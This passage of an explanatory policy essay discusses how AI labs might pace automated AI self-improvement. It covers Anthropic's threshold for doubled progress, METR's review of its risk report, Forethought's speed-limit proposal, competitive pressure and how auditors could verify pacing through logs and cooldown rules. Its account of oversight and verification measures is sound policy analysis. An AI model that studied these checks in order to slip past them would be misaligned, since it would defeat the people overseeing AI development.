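"Double the rate" means two years' worth of progress in one year. The policy gives the example of a normal year in which computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined factor of 3 × 3 = 9. Two such years give 9 × 9 = 81, so doubling the rate requires a factor of 81 in one year. If computing power still only triples, algorithms have to improve by a factor of 81 / 3 = 27, which is three years' worth of algorithmic progress. In that example, Anthropic's doubling would coincide with the threefold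 software acceleration that Forethought calls dangerous. If algorithms contribute more than half of normal progress, the required acceleration in algorithms is smaller and closer to a doubling.

Anthropic told investors in an early version of its stock-market filing that it might soon meet the AI self-improvement threshold. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that the company also admitted it had not always recognized accelerations immediately. On 9 November, Anthropic published its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, which it judged, with some uncertainty, not to meet the threshold. The next day it stated that it had met the threshold, basing this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and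 the other is about where the company's research is heading.

METR agrees in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If so, nearly four months passed before Anthropic announced it. METR's measurements can't settle the question, because a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8 includes values on both sides of 2. The policy at least lets Anthropic act on what it expects, without waiting for certainty.

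Meeting the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to slow down. Under its policy, the company then plans to fund ambitious security research, keep and analyze logs of all critical AI development, test its models for dangerous tendencies, and publish the findings in risk reports that at least one outside expert reviews. A full outside review becomes mandatory when a report on a model that crosses the threshold omits information a safety researcher would need. Since Anthropic based its announcement on future models, that duty may not apply until it judges that a particular model has crossed the threshold. The company would delay development if it had such a model, or was about to, and had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have one. That condition is very hard to meet when several laboratories are closely matched.

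Forethought's proposal has the opposite default. If the pace doubled, a laboratory would pause unless it already had protections such as an outside body that approves major decisions and security that could withstand a foreign government.

### Lost benefits

A slower pace delays AI's benefits. If progress falls from double speed to normal speed, a medical advance that was a year away is now two years away. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, warns that fear of self-improving AI could lead to bans on progress in fields such as biomedicine and to neglect of economic growth and national security. The essay accepts one limit, that people should keep real control over AI development and laws should enforce this worldwide. It objects to treating all use of AI in AI research as dangerous, because developers have long worked that way.

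Fist and Khan answer that pacing would redirect effort and needn't reduce it. If companies automate their own research less, they can use the people and computing power to spread existing AI more widely and apply it in other sciences. That is plausible for computing power, which can run a drug-discovery program as easily as an experiment on a new model. It is less convincing for researchers, whose skills are harder to transfer. Fist and Khan don't estimate how much of the loss this would recover, but limiting only the riskiest research would clearly cause a smaller loss than slowing everything.

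### Less careful rivals

Anthropic used to promise to meet its strictest safety standards whatever other companies did. It says it dropped that promise because a laboratory that slows down alone may hand the lead to one that takes fewer precautions. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz concludes from the company's filing that Anthropic will bring in outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only together with the rest of the industry. In the filing, Anthropic also describes using AI to build better AI as necessary to keep up with competitors.

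Forethought's speed limit has an exception for the same situation. A laboratory may exceed its limit if it would otherwise fall behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor. The word "demonstrably" matters because if each laboratory may judge its rivals for itself, every one of them can find a reason to speed up, and they all end up moving as fast as the least careful one.

A law would remove that excuse among US companies because it would bind them all at once. It would not bind laboratories in other countries, which is why the open letter calls for an international effort. Fist and Khan also want to extend the US lead to give the country time to spare for safety. Extending it by building stronger models faster is in some tension with pacing, but the United States could also do so by restricting exports of advanced chips.

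### Verification

An agreement to go slower does little if nobody can tell who is breaking it. Companies can roughly estimate how many chips a rival owns, but better algorithms aren't visible outside the laboratory. Sarma and colleagues found that leading laboratories don't systematically report how much of their research AI does, how much computing power goes to experiments that AI directs, or how much of their improvement comes from AI's ideas. Anthropic has since begun to publish some of these figures, but they come from its own records, and the share of work that AI leads doesn't measure how fast the models are improving.

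Outside evaluators can see more, but the public then has to trust them. Anthropic removed from the published assessment most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. The second reason is serious, because publishing a method for speeding up AI development would defeat the purpose of measuring the acceleration. A government agency could see the evidence without publishing it. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has given leading developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors.

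A limit on pace is hard to check because auditors have to estimate how fast capabilities are growing and how fast they would have grown without the limit. One of Kaplan's alternatives would be much easier to check. A laboratory would keep a new model out of internal use for a period before letting it help build its successor. He doesn't specify how long. The rule would work like the cooldown on the refund agent, and an auditor with access to the company's logs could check it by comparing two dates.
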